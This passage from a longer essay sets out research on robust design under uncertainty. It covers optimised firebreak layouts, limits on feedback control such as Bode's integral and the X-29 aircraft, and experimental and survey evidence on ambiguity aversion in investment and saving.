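This is smallest when s = (k/p)^(2/3). Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches are therefore 100 times larger.

For example, suppose 64 of every 65 sparks land in the stormy half of a forest and the other lands in the calm half. If k is 1/260, the best design has 32 patches in the stormy half, each covering 1.6 percent of the forest, and two in the calm half, each covering 25 percent. Firebreaks take up 3.8 percent of the land and the average fire burns 1.9 percent, which leaves a yield of 94.2 percent. Nearly all fires are small, but one in 65 destroys a quarter of the forest.

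When the density of sparks varies smoothly, fire sizes follow a power law, so very large fires are much more common than under a bell curve. If the sparks follow a bell curve in both directions, the chance that one lands where the density is below p is proportional to p. Under the best design p equals k/s^(3/2), so the chance of a fire of size s or more is proportional to s^(−3/2). Fires at least four times as large are therefore only eight times rarer. Large fires are this common because the forester builds fewer firebreaks where sparks are rare.

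### Gaps and unexpected sparks

A single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through. In the two-part forest, one such tree between a small patch and a large one raises the average burned area from 1.9 to 2.7 percent of the forest. Sparks are four times as likely to hit the small patch as the large one, and a spark there can now burn more than a quarter of the forest. Carlson and Doyle note that small changes make no such difference in a randomly planted forest.

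Fires do more damage when the forest was designed for the wrong pattern of sparks. Carlson and Doyle took a forest designed for a bell-shaped distribution of sparks and exposed it to evenly spread sparks, and large fires became more common than small ones. In the two-part forest, designed for one stormy half and one calm half, evenly spread sparks reduce the yield from 94.2 to 82.9 percent. If the stormy and calm halves swap places, the yield falls to 71.5 percent.

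Engineers would call this forest's design robust to sparks. Unlike a maxmin design, though, this one maximises expected yield under a single spark distribution that the forester fully trusts.

### What safer designs cost

Newman and colleagues object to the original design even when the forecast is right, because it allows disastrous fires too often. They give the forester a utility of (1 − s)^α/α when a fire burns a share s of the forest. The forester's relative risk aversion is 1 − α, so at α = 1 the forester cares only about average yield, and at lower values large fires count for more. They simulate this forester on a 128 × 128 grid with a bell-shaped distribution of sparks.

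| α | Relative risk aversion | Mean yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.904 |
| −3 | 4 | 0.900 |
| −5 | 6 | 0.888 |

When α is negative, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad, so the forester chooses a design in which this cannot happen. Avoiding total loss lowers yield by less than half a percentage point at α = −3 and by 1.6 points at α = −5.

Newman and colleagues conjecture that such a forest would also suffer less from gaps and changed sparks, because its largest patches are smaller. The two-part forest supports the conjecture about changed sparks. The next table compares the original design with a risk-averse one and with the choices of two maxmin foresters. One thinks up to 10 percent of sparks could land in the calm half, while the other allows any probabilities for where the spark lands.

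| Forester | Patch size, stormy half | Patch size, calm half | Land cleared | Yield if the forecast is right | Yield if sparks are evenly spread | Yield if the halves swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises expected yield | 1.6% | 25.0% | 3.8% | 94.2% | 82.9% | 71.5% |
| Risk-averse, α = −3 | 1.5% | 15.8% | 4.1% | 94.2% | 87.2% | 80.3% |
| Maxmin, up to 10% of sparks in the calm half | 1.7% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 93.8% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
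| Maxmin, any sparks | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Risk aversion lowers the result by less than a tenth of a point if the forecast is right and raises it by almost nine points if the halves swap. This forester still trusts the forecast, so the protection against a wrong one is a by-product of risk aversion.

A maxmin rule guarantees performance only under the models the agent included. The first maxmin forester has an expected yield of at least 93.4 percent under every distribution in the set. Swapping the two halves gives a distribution outside that set, and the yield falls to 88.5 percent.

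The last forester divides the land into equal parts, as an investor who distrusts every stock to the same degree splits a portfolio evenly. A spark then burns the same area wherever it falls. This is a perfect hedge, but it lowers yield by 1.6 points when the forecast is right.

Distrust also leads these foresters to clear more land for firebreaks, up to 4.9 percent instead of 3.8, which increases protection but leaves room for fewer trees. Since firebreaks have no other use in the model, this is hedging rather than accumulation. Carlson and Doyle describe a similar practice among engineers, who often accept a yield below the peak and leave some spare capacity to cope with design flaws or several sparks at once.

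### Many owners and very large forests

Firebreaks can also end up evenly spread without a central plan. Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, divided a 128 × 128 model forest into equal plots whose owners cared only about their own trees. Lightning was most likely near one corner, and a single owner of the whole forest put most firebreaks there. When there were 16 owners, they spread the firebreaks almost evenly, because each needed protection from fires that started on other people's land.

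The researchers then moved the centre of the lightning to a random place. This harmed forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners much less than it harmed the forest with one owner. Those with fewer than about 256 owners also did nearly as well as the single-owner forest under the original lightning. But very large fires became more common as the number of owners grew. In the extreme case, where each cell has its own owner and trees cost nothing, everyone plants a tree and any spark burns the entire forest.

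A bigger forest needs a smaller share of its land for firebreaks. On a 32 × 32 grid, two straight firebreaks in each direction leave nine patches of 100 trees, and the yield is at least 78 percent wherever the spark lands. On a grid 10,000 cells wide, a firebreak every 100 cells takes up 2 percent of the land and limits each fire to about 0.01 percent of it. The yield is about 98 percent for any spark distribution.

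This apparent reason for a distrustful forester to acquire more land comes from a grid model that counts only the missing trees as a loss. *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, by Manning, Carlson and Doyle, treats the result as a flaw in the model. Real firebreaks are expensive to cut and maintain, so the share of resources spent on protection need not vanish as a forest grows.

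### Comparing the theory with real systems

Researchers have mostly tested the theory by comparing its power laws with data, and at first the two did not match. The table shows the exponent for fires on a two-dimensional landscape, and how much rarer fires become when the minimum size quadruples.

| Source | Exponent | Fires at least four times as large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newman and colleagues' solution | −3/2 | 8 times rarer |
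| Carlson and Doyle's simulation | About −1 | 4 times rarer |
| Real forest fires | −1/2 | 2 times rarer |

Newman and colleagues suggest that the earlier simulation may have produced too few data points for an accurate estimate. Their own solution is further from the real fires, which have an even heavier tail.

Manning and colleagues later traced much of the disagreement to the density of firebreaks. The exponent is −3/2 when firebreaks are so dense that patch size changes almost smoothly from place to place. It is −1/2 when firebreaks are scarce and the data combine records from many separately optimised systems. They report that the version with scarce firebreaks agrees well with data on wildfires, web file sizes and power outages, and they know of no clear real example of the dense version.

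A matching exponent is weak evidence that anyone optimised the system, because a rival theory, self-organized criticality, also predicts power laws in systems that drift to a tipping point on their own. Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, add that the data often fit a power law poorly. In their plots, the data on wildfires and internet files do not follow one over the whole range. They also cite a re-analysis by Clauset and colleagues, which found that some supposed power laws were exponential or log-normal distributions.

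Carlson and Doyle propose a more direct test, which is to disturb the structure and see whether performance collapses. The Reynolds number measures how strongly a flow tends towards turbulence. Water in a straight, smooth pipe can flow without turbulence at a Reynolds number of 100,000, whereas in a rough or twisting pipe turbulence starts below 1,000. But the smooth flow is very sensitive to slight roughness or vibration. Marie Csete and Doyle argued in 2002 that organisms and advanced technology are alike in this respect. Both use layers of feedback to cope with uncertain surroundings and imprecise parts, and this hidden complexity shows mainly in rare, cascading failures.

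### What feedback cannot remove

Feedback systems measure a disturbance and respond to it, and for these systems the trade-off is a theorem. The sensitivity S(ω) is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω. A value below 1 means that feedback suppresses the disturbance. In the 1940s the engineer Hendrik Bode proved that

∫ log|S(ω)| dω = 0,

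where the integral covers all frequencies from zero to infinity. This holds if the system is stable without feedback and the response of the whole loop dies away quickly enough at high frequencies. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances, so it must be positive somewhere else. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part raises another.

The same law applies to the pump in the flooded field. The table shows the sensitivity with the original pump, which cuts the share of water left after a day from 80 to 50 percent, and with a stronger pump, which leaves no water.

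| Disturbance | Pump leaves 50 percent | Pump leaves nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same push every day | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A cycle lasting eight days | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| A cycle lasting four days | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| A push that changes direction daily | 1.20 | 1.80 |

The logarithm of the sensitivity averages exactly zero over all frequencies for either pump. The stronger pump halves the effect of steady rain compared with the weaker one, but it makes the effect of daily reversals 80 percent worse than it would be with no pump. A farmer who guards only against slow changes would not notice this problem until the weather changed.

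Systems that are unstable without feedback face a worse trade-off. If an uncorrected deviation grows like e^(pt), the integral equals πp instead of zero, so amplification must outweigh suppression. In *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) compares the conserved quantity to dirt, which an engineer can move but never get rid of.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Bode's integral limits every controller, but a controller can also be fragile because its designer optimised it for one model. In Doyle's famous 1978 example, the controller receives noisy measurements of an unstable system and minimises a combined measure of expected error and control effort. The design assumes that the model is exactly right, including the statistics of the noise.

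Doyle then asked what happens if the actuator, the device that carries out the controller's commands, is a times as strong as the model assumes. The system can remain stable only if

1 + (1 − a)fd > 0.

Here f measures how strongly the controller acts on its estimate of the system's state, and d measures how strongly it revises that estimate after a measurement. The optimal values are f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + v), where q is the weight on errors and v is the strength of the random disturbances relative to the measurement noise.

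If q and v are both 60, then f and d are both 10 and a must be below 1.01. An actuator just over 1 percent stronger than expected makes errors grow without limit. Raising q or v shrinks the margin further and can make it arbitrarily small.

Like the forester, this controller handles the disturbances in its model as well as possible, and nothing in the model justifies sacrificing performance for a wider margin. H-infinity control can guard against actuator errors, but only if the designer thinks of them.

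### Whether more capacity helps

In principle, an engineer could spread the unwanted amplification thinly enough over high frequencies that it hardly mattered. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, point out that this is rarely practical because it would require excessive bandwidth. The controller would have to respond accurately at extremely high speeds. Stein therefore focuses on available bandwidth, the highest frequency at which the real system still responds as its model predicts. The suppression and nearly all the amplification must occur below that frequency.

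He applies this to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. It was so unstable that flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. At its worst p was 6 per second, which means that a deviation doubled in about 0.12 seconds. If B is the available bandwidth and b is the frequency up to which the feedback should perform well, the smallest possible peak in sensitivity is about

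exp((πp + b)/B).

The table uses the X-29's values of p = 6 and b = 3. Frequencies are in radians per second, and one cycle per second is about 6.3 radians per second.

| Available bandwidth B | Smallest possible peak |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 2.98 |
| 40 (Stein's estimate for the X-29) | 1.73 |
| 60 | 1.44 |
| 80 | 1.31 |

A peak of about 1.3 would have guaranteed the margins that military standards required. Several design teams looked for an acceptable controller but found none, so the aircraft needed special permission to fly without meeting the standard. Stein recommends an available bandwidth of at least ten times p, which would be 60 here.

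More bandwidth eases the trade-off. Doubling it from 40 to 80 would lower the peak from 1.73 to 1.31. Engineers could instead keep the peak at 1.73 and raise b from 3 to about 25, which would give good performance over a much wider range of frequencies. An engineer who distrusts the surroundings therefore has a reason to acquire faster equipment. However, each further increase in bandwidth helps less. Halving the aircraft's instability would lower the peak to 1.36, almost as much as doubling the bandwidth.

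Engineers can also gain bandwidth by improving the control law, without buying anything. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) rechecked the X-29 using detailed NASA models. In one of its control modes, the actuators and basic control law gave an available bandwidth of about 25. Sensors and filters reduced this to 16, and a better control law then raised it to 40.

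Grauer also applied the method to the X-59, a supersonic aircraft that NASA designed to make a quieter sonic boom. An estimate based only on the hardware put the peaks too low, but direct checks of the models showed adequate safety margins. Grauer concludes that Stein's method is useful for explaining the limits but too imprecise for designing a controller.

Stronger actuators also let a system recover from larger deviations. Suppose a deviation x grows at a rate of px and the actuator can push back at a rate of at most U. If x exceeds U/p, the actuator can no longer stop the growth. Doubling U doubles this threshold, but for any finite U, some deviations are too large to correct. How fast the actuator can move matters too. When a prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed in 1989, press reports blamed control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces could not move fast enough.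 Its makers responded by redesigning the control laws.

This is a reason to acquire capacity, but the capacity is specialised, like the farmer's drain. Faster actuators make one aircraft easier to control but don't help with failures elsewhere.

### Copies and different designs

Aircraft designers also protect against failures by installing several copies of a controller and following the majority. Stein explains that surviving f failures takes 2f + 1 copies. Even very good electronic equipment fails about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Suppose each copy independently has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and a design error shared by all copies causes another 10 failures per million hours.

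| Identical copies | Failures per million hours from independent faults | Total with the shared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 10 |

Going from one copy to three prevents almost all failures, but going from three to five prevents very few, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared error. An engineer whose model contained only independent faults would expect five copies to be 300 times safer than three, but they are only about 1.3 times safer.

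A backup with a different design can protect against the shared error. The X-29 had three digital channels and three analog backups with much simpler control laws. The Space Shuttle had four matching digital channels and a fifth that differed from them. Some aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, use different designs even for their main channels. But channels with different hardware and software produce slightly different outputs even when all of them work, which makes it harder to tell when one has failed.

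## Laboratory experiments on ambiguous investments

Economists have to infer from people's choices how much they distrust their models, but in a laboratory they can at least control what people know. In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014) asked 154 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, to invest in securities, some with known probabilities of paying out and others with unknown ones.

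### One known probability and two unknown ones

In each of 50 rounds, subjects divided a budget among three securities. Each security paid one token, worth 50 cents, in one of three possible states and nothing in the other two. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3. They knew only that the probabilities of the other two, A and B, added up to 2/3. Prices varied across rounds, and subjects saw no results between rounds. At the end, each subject was paid for one round picked by the computer.

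A subject who buys equal amounts of A and B receives that amount with a probability of exactly 2/3, so the unknown split no longer matters. Suppose a subject with logarithmic utility has 60 to spend, and A and the known security each cost 1. The table shows how much of A and B three kinds of subject would buy. All three also buy 20 units of the known security.

| Price of B | Trusts 1/3 for A and for B | Maxmin, A and B each between 0.27 and 0.40 | Maxmin, any split possible |
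| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |
| 1.25 | 20 and 16 | 17.8 and 17.8 | 17.8 and 17.8 |
| 1.50 | 20 and 13.3 | 16 and 16 | 16 and 16 |
| 2.00 | 20 and 10 | 16 and 12 | 13.3 and 13.3 |

The trusting subject buys less of B as soon as it costs more than A. The subject in the third column waits until B costs more than about 1.5 times as much. If B costs 1.25 times as much as A, a subject who holds equal amounts of both can exchange one unit of B for 1.25 units of A. But the subject would then have less in state B than in state A, so the worst-case probabilities would be 0.40 for B and 0.27 for A. The exchange is therefore worthwhile only if B costs more than 0.40/0.27, or about 1.5, times as much as A. The banker refused to trade flood claims because of the same kink.

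In the smooth ambiguity model, an agent buys equal amounts of the two assets only when their prices are equal. Prices varied almost continuously in the experiment, so such an agent would almost never buy exactly equal amounts.

### How many people hedged

Very risk-averse people also buy similar amounts of everything, whether or not they know the odds. Ahn and colleagues therefore compared how evenly people split their purchases between A and B with how evenly they split them in the two pairs that included the known security. They excluded portfolios that paid about the same in all three states or almost nothing in one of them. In 32.4 percent of the remaining portfolios, A and B each made up between 45 and 55 percent of their combined amount. For the other two pairs, the figures were 26.4 and 28.2 percent. Ambiguity therefore seems to account for only about 4 to 6 percentage points of the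 balancing, so most of it must have another cause.

Ahn and colleagues also estimated α for each subject, the fraction of the 2/3 probability shared by states A and B that the subject assigns to whichever pays less. A subject with α = 0.5 is neutral, and one with a higher α is ambiguity-averse. They could not reject neutrality for 65.6 percent of subjects. Another 24.7 percent were significantly ambiguity-averse, and 9.7 percent preferred ambiguity. The median α was 0.506, which leads to equal holdings of the A and B securities only if their prices are within about 2 percent of each other. A tenth of subjects had an α above 0.632, which is enough to keep the holdings equal until one security costs 1.7 times as much as the other.

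Ahn and colleagues describe an α of 1 as the behaviour of a maxmin agent, and no subject had an α that high. However, this rules out only maxmin agents who consider every split possible. The more moderate maxmin subject in the table has an α of 0.6 and makes the same choices as someone who considers every split possible but gives the worst one a weight of only 60 percent.

Some of the apparent ambiguity aversion may also be pessimism about known odds. When Ahn and colleagues added a measure of such pessimism to their model, the share of significantly ambiguity-averse subjects fell from 24.7 to 10.4 percent. Mukerji and Tallon's comparison of two assets addresses this problem.

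An earlier experiment by Yoram Halevy classed only 28 of 142 subjects as neutral to ambiguity. Ahn and colleagues point out that Halevy did not allow for random error, so any small inconsistency could count as an attitude to ambiguity. Their own method can instead class too many subjects as neutral, because a statistical test on 50 noisy choices per person can miss mild ambiguity aversion.

### Scoring choices without a formula

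The estimates of α assume a particular formula for utility, and they can be distorted if that formula is wrong or a subject's choices contradict each other. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 154 subjects without assuming a formula for utility.

Their score measures how much money a subject appears to waste. Suppose someone buys portfolio X when portfolio Y would have cost 5 percent less, and on another screen buys Y when X would have cost 10 percent less. The first choice implies that they prefer X, and the second that they prefer Y. If both budgets had been 5 percent smaller, Y would have been just out of reach on the first screen, and the contradiction would disappear. The score is therefore 0.95, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent subject.

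Dembo and colleagues apply the same idea to specific theories by measuring how far they must shrink the budgets before some version of the theory fits all 50 of a subject's choices. The table shows the percentage of subjects who score above each of three levels.

| Theory | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility, each state at 1/3 | 53.9 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
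| A single probability of 1/3 for each state | 66.2 | 44.8 | 22.1 |
| Kinked model, any α | 70.8 | 39.6 | 15.6 |
| The better of the previous two for each subject | 74.0 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| Any theory that treats A and B alike and respects the known odds | 83.1 | 68.2 | 38.3 |

The second theory requires subjects to treat all three states as equally likely and never choose a portfolio with clearly worse chances. They need not maximise expected utility, so they can be pessimistic about known odds. This theory explains the choices of 44.8 percent of subjects better than the kinked model does, the kinked model is better for 42.9 percent, and the two tie for the rest.

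One subject bought nearly equal amounts of A and B on almost every screen. This subject's score is 0.66 under expected utility and 0.85 under the kinked model. The difference is much smaller for most subjects. Using whichever model fits each subject better raises the score by an average of 0.038 over expected utility, or nearly 4 percent of the budget.

The best-fitting α averages slightly above one half, and nearly all subjects are below 0.65, which suggests mild ambiguity aversion. Someone with an α of 0.65 would keep equal amounts of A and B until one cost about 1.9 times as much as the other.

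Some of the rise from 28.6 to 50.0 percent would occur even if nobody disliked ambiguity, because the analysis became more flexible. The kinked model includes expected utility as a special case, so it can never score lower, and picking the better of two theories for each subject adds more flexibility.

Dembo and colleagues checked whether flexibility alone could explain the results by simulating subjects who chose at random but fitted the single-probability theory as well as the real subjects did. Moving from that theory to the broadest one in the table raised the real subjects' scores more than the simulated subjects' scores. This is good evidence that people treat A and B differently from the known security, but it does not single out the kinked model.

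In a comparison experiment, 168 other people knew that each state had a probability of 1/3. Expected utility fitted both groups about equally well. If strong ambiguity aversion were common, expected utility should have fitted the first group worse. A useful further test would fit the kinked model to the second group, treating one state as if it were the only one with a known probability. Any improvement in fit could not come from ambiguity, because this group knew all three probabilities.

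### When the payment method is a hedge

Paying for one randomly chosen round stops subjects from spreading their risk over 50 payments, but it can also hide ambiguity aversion. Suppose a bag holds two chips, each of which could be red or blue. In one question, a subject can bet on drawing red from the bag or take a bet with a known 50 percent chance. A second question offers the same choice with blue. If the experimenter pays for one question at random, betting on the bag both times gives a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the bag holds, as does flipping a coin to choose a colour for Ellsberg's urn. An ambiguity-averse subject who treats the session as a single decision can therefore choose the bag twice and appear ambiguity-neutral.

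In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) had more than 400 subjects choose between bets on a bag with one red and one blue chip and bets on a bag with unknown colours. According to Dembo and colleagues' summary, paying subjects for one randomly selected choice roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion, and about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices. Many people who dislike ambiguity therefore seem to recognise a mixture as a hedge, as Schmeidler's axiom requires.

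Ahn and colleagues think this was much harder in their experiment, because subjects did not know which prices would come next. But Greinecker and Kuzmics's argument about limit orders suggests that they did not need to know. A subject can follow the rule of buying more of whichever of A and B is cheaper. Since the computer draws both prices in the same way, this rule is as likely to favour A as B in the round that counts. The unknown split therefore does not affect the rule's expected utility, and a maxmin subject who chose a rule for the whole session would behave like someone who trusts a probability of 1/3 for each state.

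It is unclear how many people think this way, but those who do would look neutral. Subjects who buy equal amounts of A and B at unequal prices are probably judging each screen separately.

### Leaving the ambiguity to other traders

In a market, other traders must hold whatever the hedgers avoid. Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues (2010), in *Ambiguity in Asset Markets*, found that attitudes to ambiguity varied widely among traders in experimental financial markets and affected both prices and holdings. According to Ahn and colleagues' summary of the experiment, sufficiently ambiguity-averse traders refused to hold securities with ambiguous payoffs.

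An example shows how such traders can move prices. Suppose there are 10 units of A and 5 of B for each trader, and all traders are equally wealthy and have logarithmic utility. If everyone considers A and B equally likely, B costs twice as much as A because it is half as plentiful. Now suppose half the traders are maxmin agents who consider any split of probability between A and B possible.

| | Units of A | Units of B |
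| --- | --- | --- |
| Each trader, if all trust equal odds | 10 | 5 |
| Each maxmin trader, if half are maxmin | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Each trusting trader, if half are maxmin | 13.9 | 3.9 |

The maxmin traders sell some A to buy more B, which raises the price of B to about 3.6 times that of A. The trusting traders take on more exposure because the new prices make it worthwhile. The traders' total holdings do not change.

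Individual attitudes are harder to measure in such markets. As Ahn and colleagues note, researchers cannot observe what each trader believes, so a trader who avoids a security may just think it is unlikely to pay.

Ambiguity can also change how prices develop over time. *On Booms That Never Bust* reports on markets in which traders exchanged an asset whose underlying value was either risky or ambiguous. Prices tended to be lower with ambiguity, which fits ambiguity aversion. Bubbles formed in both kinds of market but crashed only in the risky one. Traders who refuse to trade over a range of prices might help explain why the ambiguous market did not crash, but this is only indirect evidence of a no-trade interval, since prices can stay high for other reasons.

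### Budgets that cannot grow

In the portfolio experiment, subjects had to spend each budget on the three securities and could not carry anything over to the next round. Subjects who distrusted the odds could respond only by changing how they divided the budget, so experiments of this kind can detect hedging but not accumulation.

The stakes were also small. In the example with a budget of 60, holding 20 tokens in every state would pay $10. Maxmin agents hedge at any stakes, but robust-control agents with a fixed penalty barely respond to ambiguity when the stakes are this small. Subjects who ignore ambiguity over $10 may therefore still worry about it when they invest their savings.

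An experiment can detect accumulation only if people can give up something now to have more later. Few experiments have combined this choice with ambiguity. Carbone and Infante (2014), in *The Effect of a Short Planning Horizon on Intertemporal Consumption Choices*, compared saving over a short simulated lifetime with certain, risky and ambiguous income. With ambiguous income, people consumed significantly less, and so saved more, than they would have under the best plan.

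### Saving with income from an unknown urn

Carbone, Georgalos and Infante (2019), in *Individual vs. Group Decision Making*, simulated a longer lifetime of 15 periods. In each period, subjects received 15 tokens if a ball drawn from an urn of black and white balls was the lucky colour, and 5 tokens otherwise. The urn always held equal numbers of the two colours, but only some subjects knew this. The others could learn about the mix only from the draws, which were made with replacement.

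Subjects then decided how many tokens to spend. Spending c tokens in a period earned 50(1 − e^(−c/10)) points, which the experimenters converted into money. Spending 10 tokens in each of two periods earned 63.2 points, while spending 5 and then 15 earned only 58.5. Savings grew by 20 percent each period, but subjects could not borrow, and tokens left at the end were worthless. The best plan was to build up savings until about the middle of the lifetime and then run them down.

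The experiment had 170 participants, some of whom decided alone and others in pairs. The table shows average income and wealth in tokens, where wealth includes the current period's income. The last column shows how much more people initially spent than the best plan allowed.

| | Income | Wealth | Early overspending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals, known urn | 9.88 | 23.59 | 4.32 |
| Individuals, unknown urn | 9.44 | 25.20 | 2.56 |
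| Pairs, known urn | 10.16 | 27.25 | 2.62 |
| Pairs, unknown urn | 10.08 | 26.03 | 3.17 |

Individuals who did not know the urn held about 7 percent more wealth than those who did, although their average income was slightly lower. Carbone and colleagues describe this as precautionary saving. But pairs held about 4 percent less wealth when they did not know the urn. Both differences are small compared with the variation in wealth, which had a standard deviation of more than 10 tokens in every treatment.

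Many subjects also found the task difficult. They typically spent too much in nine or ten of the 15 periods, and on average they seemed to plan only four or five periods ahead. Someone who looks only that far ahead will save too little for the later periods whatever they believe about the urn, which makes any effect of distrust harder to detect.

Even a clear increase in saving when the urn is unknown would not prove that people were ambiguity-averse, because a person who is neutral towards ambiguity also has a reason to save more. Carbone and colleagues did not measure attitudes to ambiguity. If the urn is known, total income over 15 periods averages 150 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 19. If the urn is unknown and a person considers every share of lucky balls from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, the average is the same but the standard deviation is about 46. A bad draw also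 makes this person think future bad draws are more likely. The points formula rewards precautionary saving against ordinary risk, so this person should save more.

A third group could separate the two explanations. Its members would know that the experimenters had chosen the urn's composition at random, with every composition equally likely, but would have just as much to learn from the draws as people with an unknown urn. If people with the unknown urn still saved more than this group, that would be much better evidence that distrust leads to accumulation.

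## Evidence from households and financial markets

Households decide how much to save as well as where to invest, and their stakes are far larger than the few dollars in an investment experiment. But researchers know less about what information households have than they do about experimental subjects. They usually measure attitudes in a survey and compare the answers with what respondents own.

### Measuring distrust in a survey

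In *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2016) gave 3,258 members of a representative US survey panel a version of Ellsberg's choice in 2012. Respondents could win $15 by drawing a purple ball, either from a box with 50 purple and 50 orange balls or from one with an unknown mix.

The next question reduced the known box to 25 purple balls if the respondent had chosen it, or increased it to 75 if they had chosen the unknown box. After up to four rounds, the researchers could estimate the matching probability, the known chance of winning that the respondent finds as good as the unknown box. Someone with a matching probability of 40 percent has an ambiguity aversion of 50 − 40 = 10 points. Both boxes pay the same prize, so risk aversion affects both equally and cancels out.

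By this measure, 52 percent of respondents were ambiguity-averse, 10 percent were neutral and 38 percent preferred ambiguity. Average ambiguity aversion was only 1.8 points, but its standard deviation was 21 points.

Respondents could not choose the winning colour, so anyone who suspected the unknown box held few purple balls would also look ambiguity-averse. The researchers checked this with 500 other people, half of whom could choose the colour, and found no significant difference between the two groups. Random error is a bigger problem, because 30 percent of respondents still chose the unknown box when offered a known box whose chance of winning was 10 percentage points above their own matching probability.

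### What ambiguity-averse households own

The table shows how holdings differ between people who are one standard deviation apart in ambiguity aversion. The controls include income, wealth, age, education, health, pension plans, financial literacy, trust in other people and risk aversion. The estimates leave out stocks in workplace retirement accounts, which people may own by default.

| Outcome | Average | Difference in percentage points | People in the estimate |
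| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owns stocks | 23% | −2.0 | 2,943 |
| Share of financial assets in stocks, among stockholders | 51.4% | −4.0 | 731 |
| Owns foreign stocks | 13.3% | −2.6 | 779 |
| Owns foreign stocks, among stockholders | 27.0% | −8.0 | 258 |
| Owns stock in their employer | 5.0% | +1.4 | 664 |

The results for foreign and employer stock are the best evidence that the survey measures something other than risk aversion. A risk-averse investor should want foreign stocks to spread risk and should avoid their employer's stock, because they could lose both their job and their savings in one bad year. Ambiguity-averse people do the opposite, which makes sense if they find their employer easier to understand than foreign companies. They accept more ordinary risk to reduce their exposure to unfamiliar odds. However, the estimate for employer stock is only weakly significant among all employees,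 and the larger estimate among stockholders, 11.7 points, is based on 155 people.

The association with stock ownership is large for an individual but small for the population. Dimmock and colleagues calculate that wealth would have to fall by about $238,000 to reduce the chance of owning stocks by the same 2 percentage points. But in another of their estimates, ambiguity-averse people are only 3.9 points less likely to own stocks than everyone else. If the ambiguity-averse half of the population behaved like the other half, ownership would rise from 23 to about 25 percent, so most people who own no stocks must have some other reason.

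### Where the studies disagree

Among people who rated their knowledge of the stock market as very low, a one-standard-deviation increase in ambiguity aversion lowered the chance of owning stocks by 4.6 percentage points. Among the rest, it lowered the chance by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that people mind ambiguity less in areas they feel they understand, but the difference between the two groups was not significant either.

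Among stockholders with very low knowledge, the same increase in ambiguity aversion was associated with a 46-percentage-point rise in the share of their stocks held in individual companies instead of funds, compared with a 13-point fall among those with more knowledge. These opposite signs fit a theory in which people who find the whole market baffling choose a few familiar companies instead. The size of the first estimate is doubtful, since both estimates come from a sample of only 319 people.

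Evidence from other countries is mixed on whether ambiguity-averse people avoid stocks. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Peter Wakker found no significant relation in a smaller Dutch survey, except among people who felt they knew little about future returns. An earlier Dutch study by Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales also found none. Findings on which stocks people choose are more consistent. Lotfi and Zenios (2022), in *Portfolio selection under ambiguity and the under-diversification puzzle*, report that Milo Bianchi and Jean-Marc Tallon found that ambiguity-averse French households preferred domestic stocks. Those households also bore more risk because they diversified less.

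Lotfi and Zenios measure the ambiguity of the assets instead of the attitudes of their owners. In their model, an investor who faces no ambiguity splits their money about evenly between the US and Canadian stock markets, while one who faces enough ambiguity about one market puts everything in the other. In the accounts of 60,000 US households at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996, they find that the least diversified portfolios were also the least exposed to ambiguity about returns. This fits the US survey, but a household that bought the companies it had heard of might own the same stocks, whatever its attitude to unknown odds.

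### More wealth, or wealth in a different form

None of these results shows that ambiguity-averse households save more. Dimmock and colleagues compare people with equal wealth, which is sensible for studying portfolios but removes any effect of distrust on wealth.

An earlier version of their study, *Ambiguity Attitudes and Economic Behavior* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2013), came closer to a test by asking how much effort households put into financial planning for retirement. Ambiguity-averse people planned slightly more, but the result was only weakly significant and disappeared when the researchers excluded people with inconsistent answers. People can also plan carefully without saving more. The 2016 article omits this result.

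The 2013 version also found no significant link between ambiguity aversion and long-term care insurance, although a maxmin agent should be keen to insure. People were more likely to have this insurance if they tended to treat all unknown chances as closer to 50–50 than they are, presumably because they overestimated a small chance of needing it. The median respondent showed this tendency when a prize depended on one of ten colours, finding the unknown box as good as a known 15 percent chance. A household can therefore buy insurance without being averse to ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense.

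Dimmock and colleagues found that standard economic and demographic characteristics explain only 4.6 percent of the variation in ambiguity attitudes. A strong link with wealth is still possible, because that figure is compatible with a correlation of about 0.2 between ambiguity attitudes and any one characteristic. Wealth in the 2016 sample had a standard deviation of about $584,000, so a correlation of that size would mean roughly $125,000 more wealth, or about 40 percent of average wealth, for each standard deviation of ambiguity aversion.

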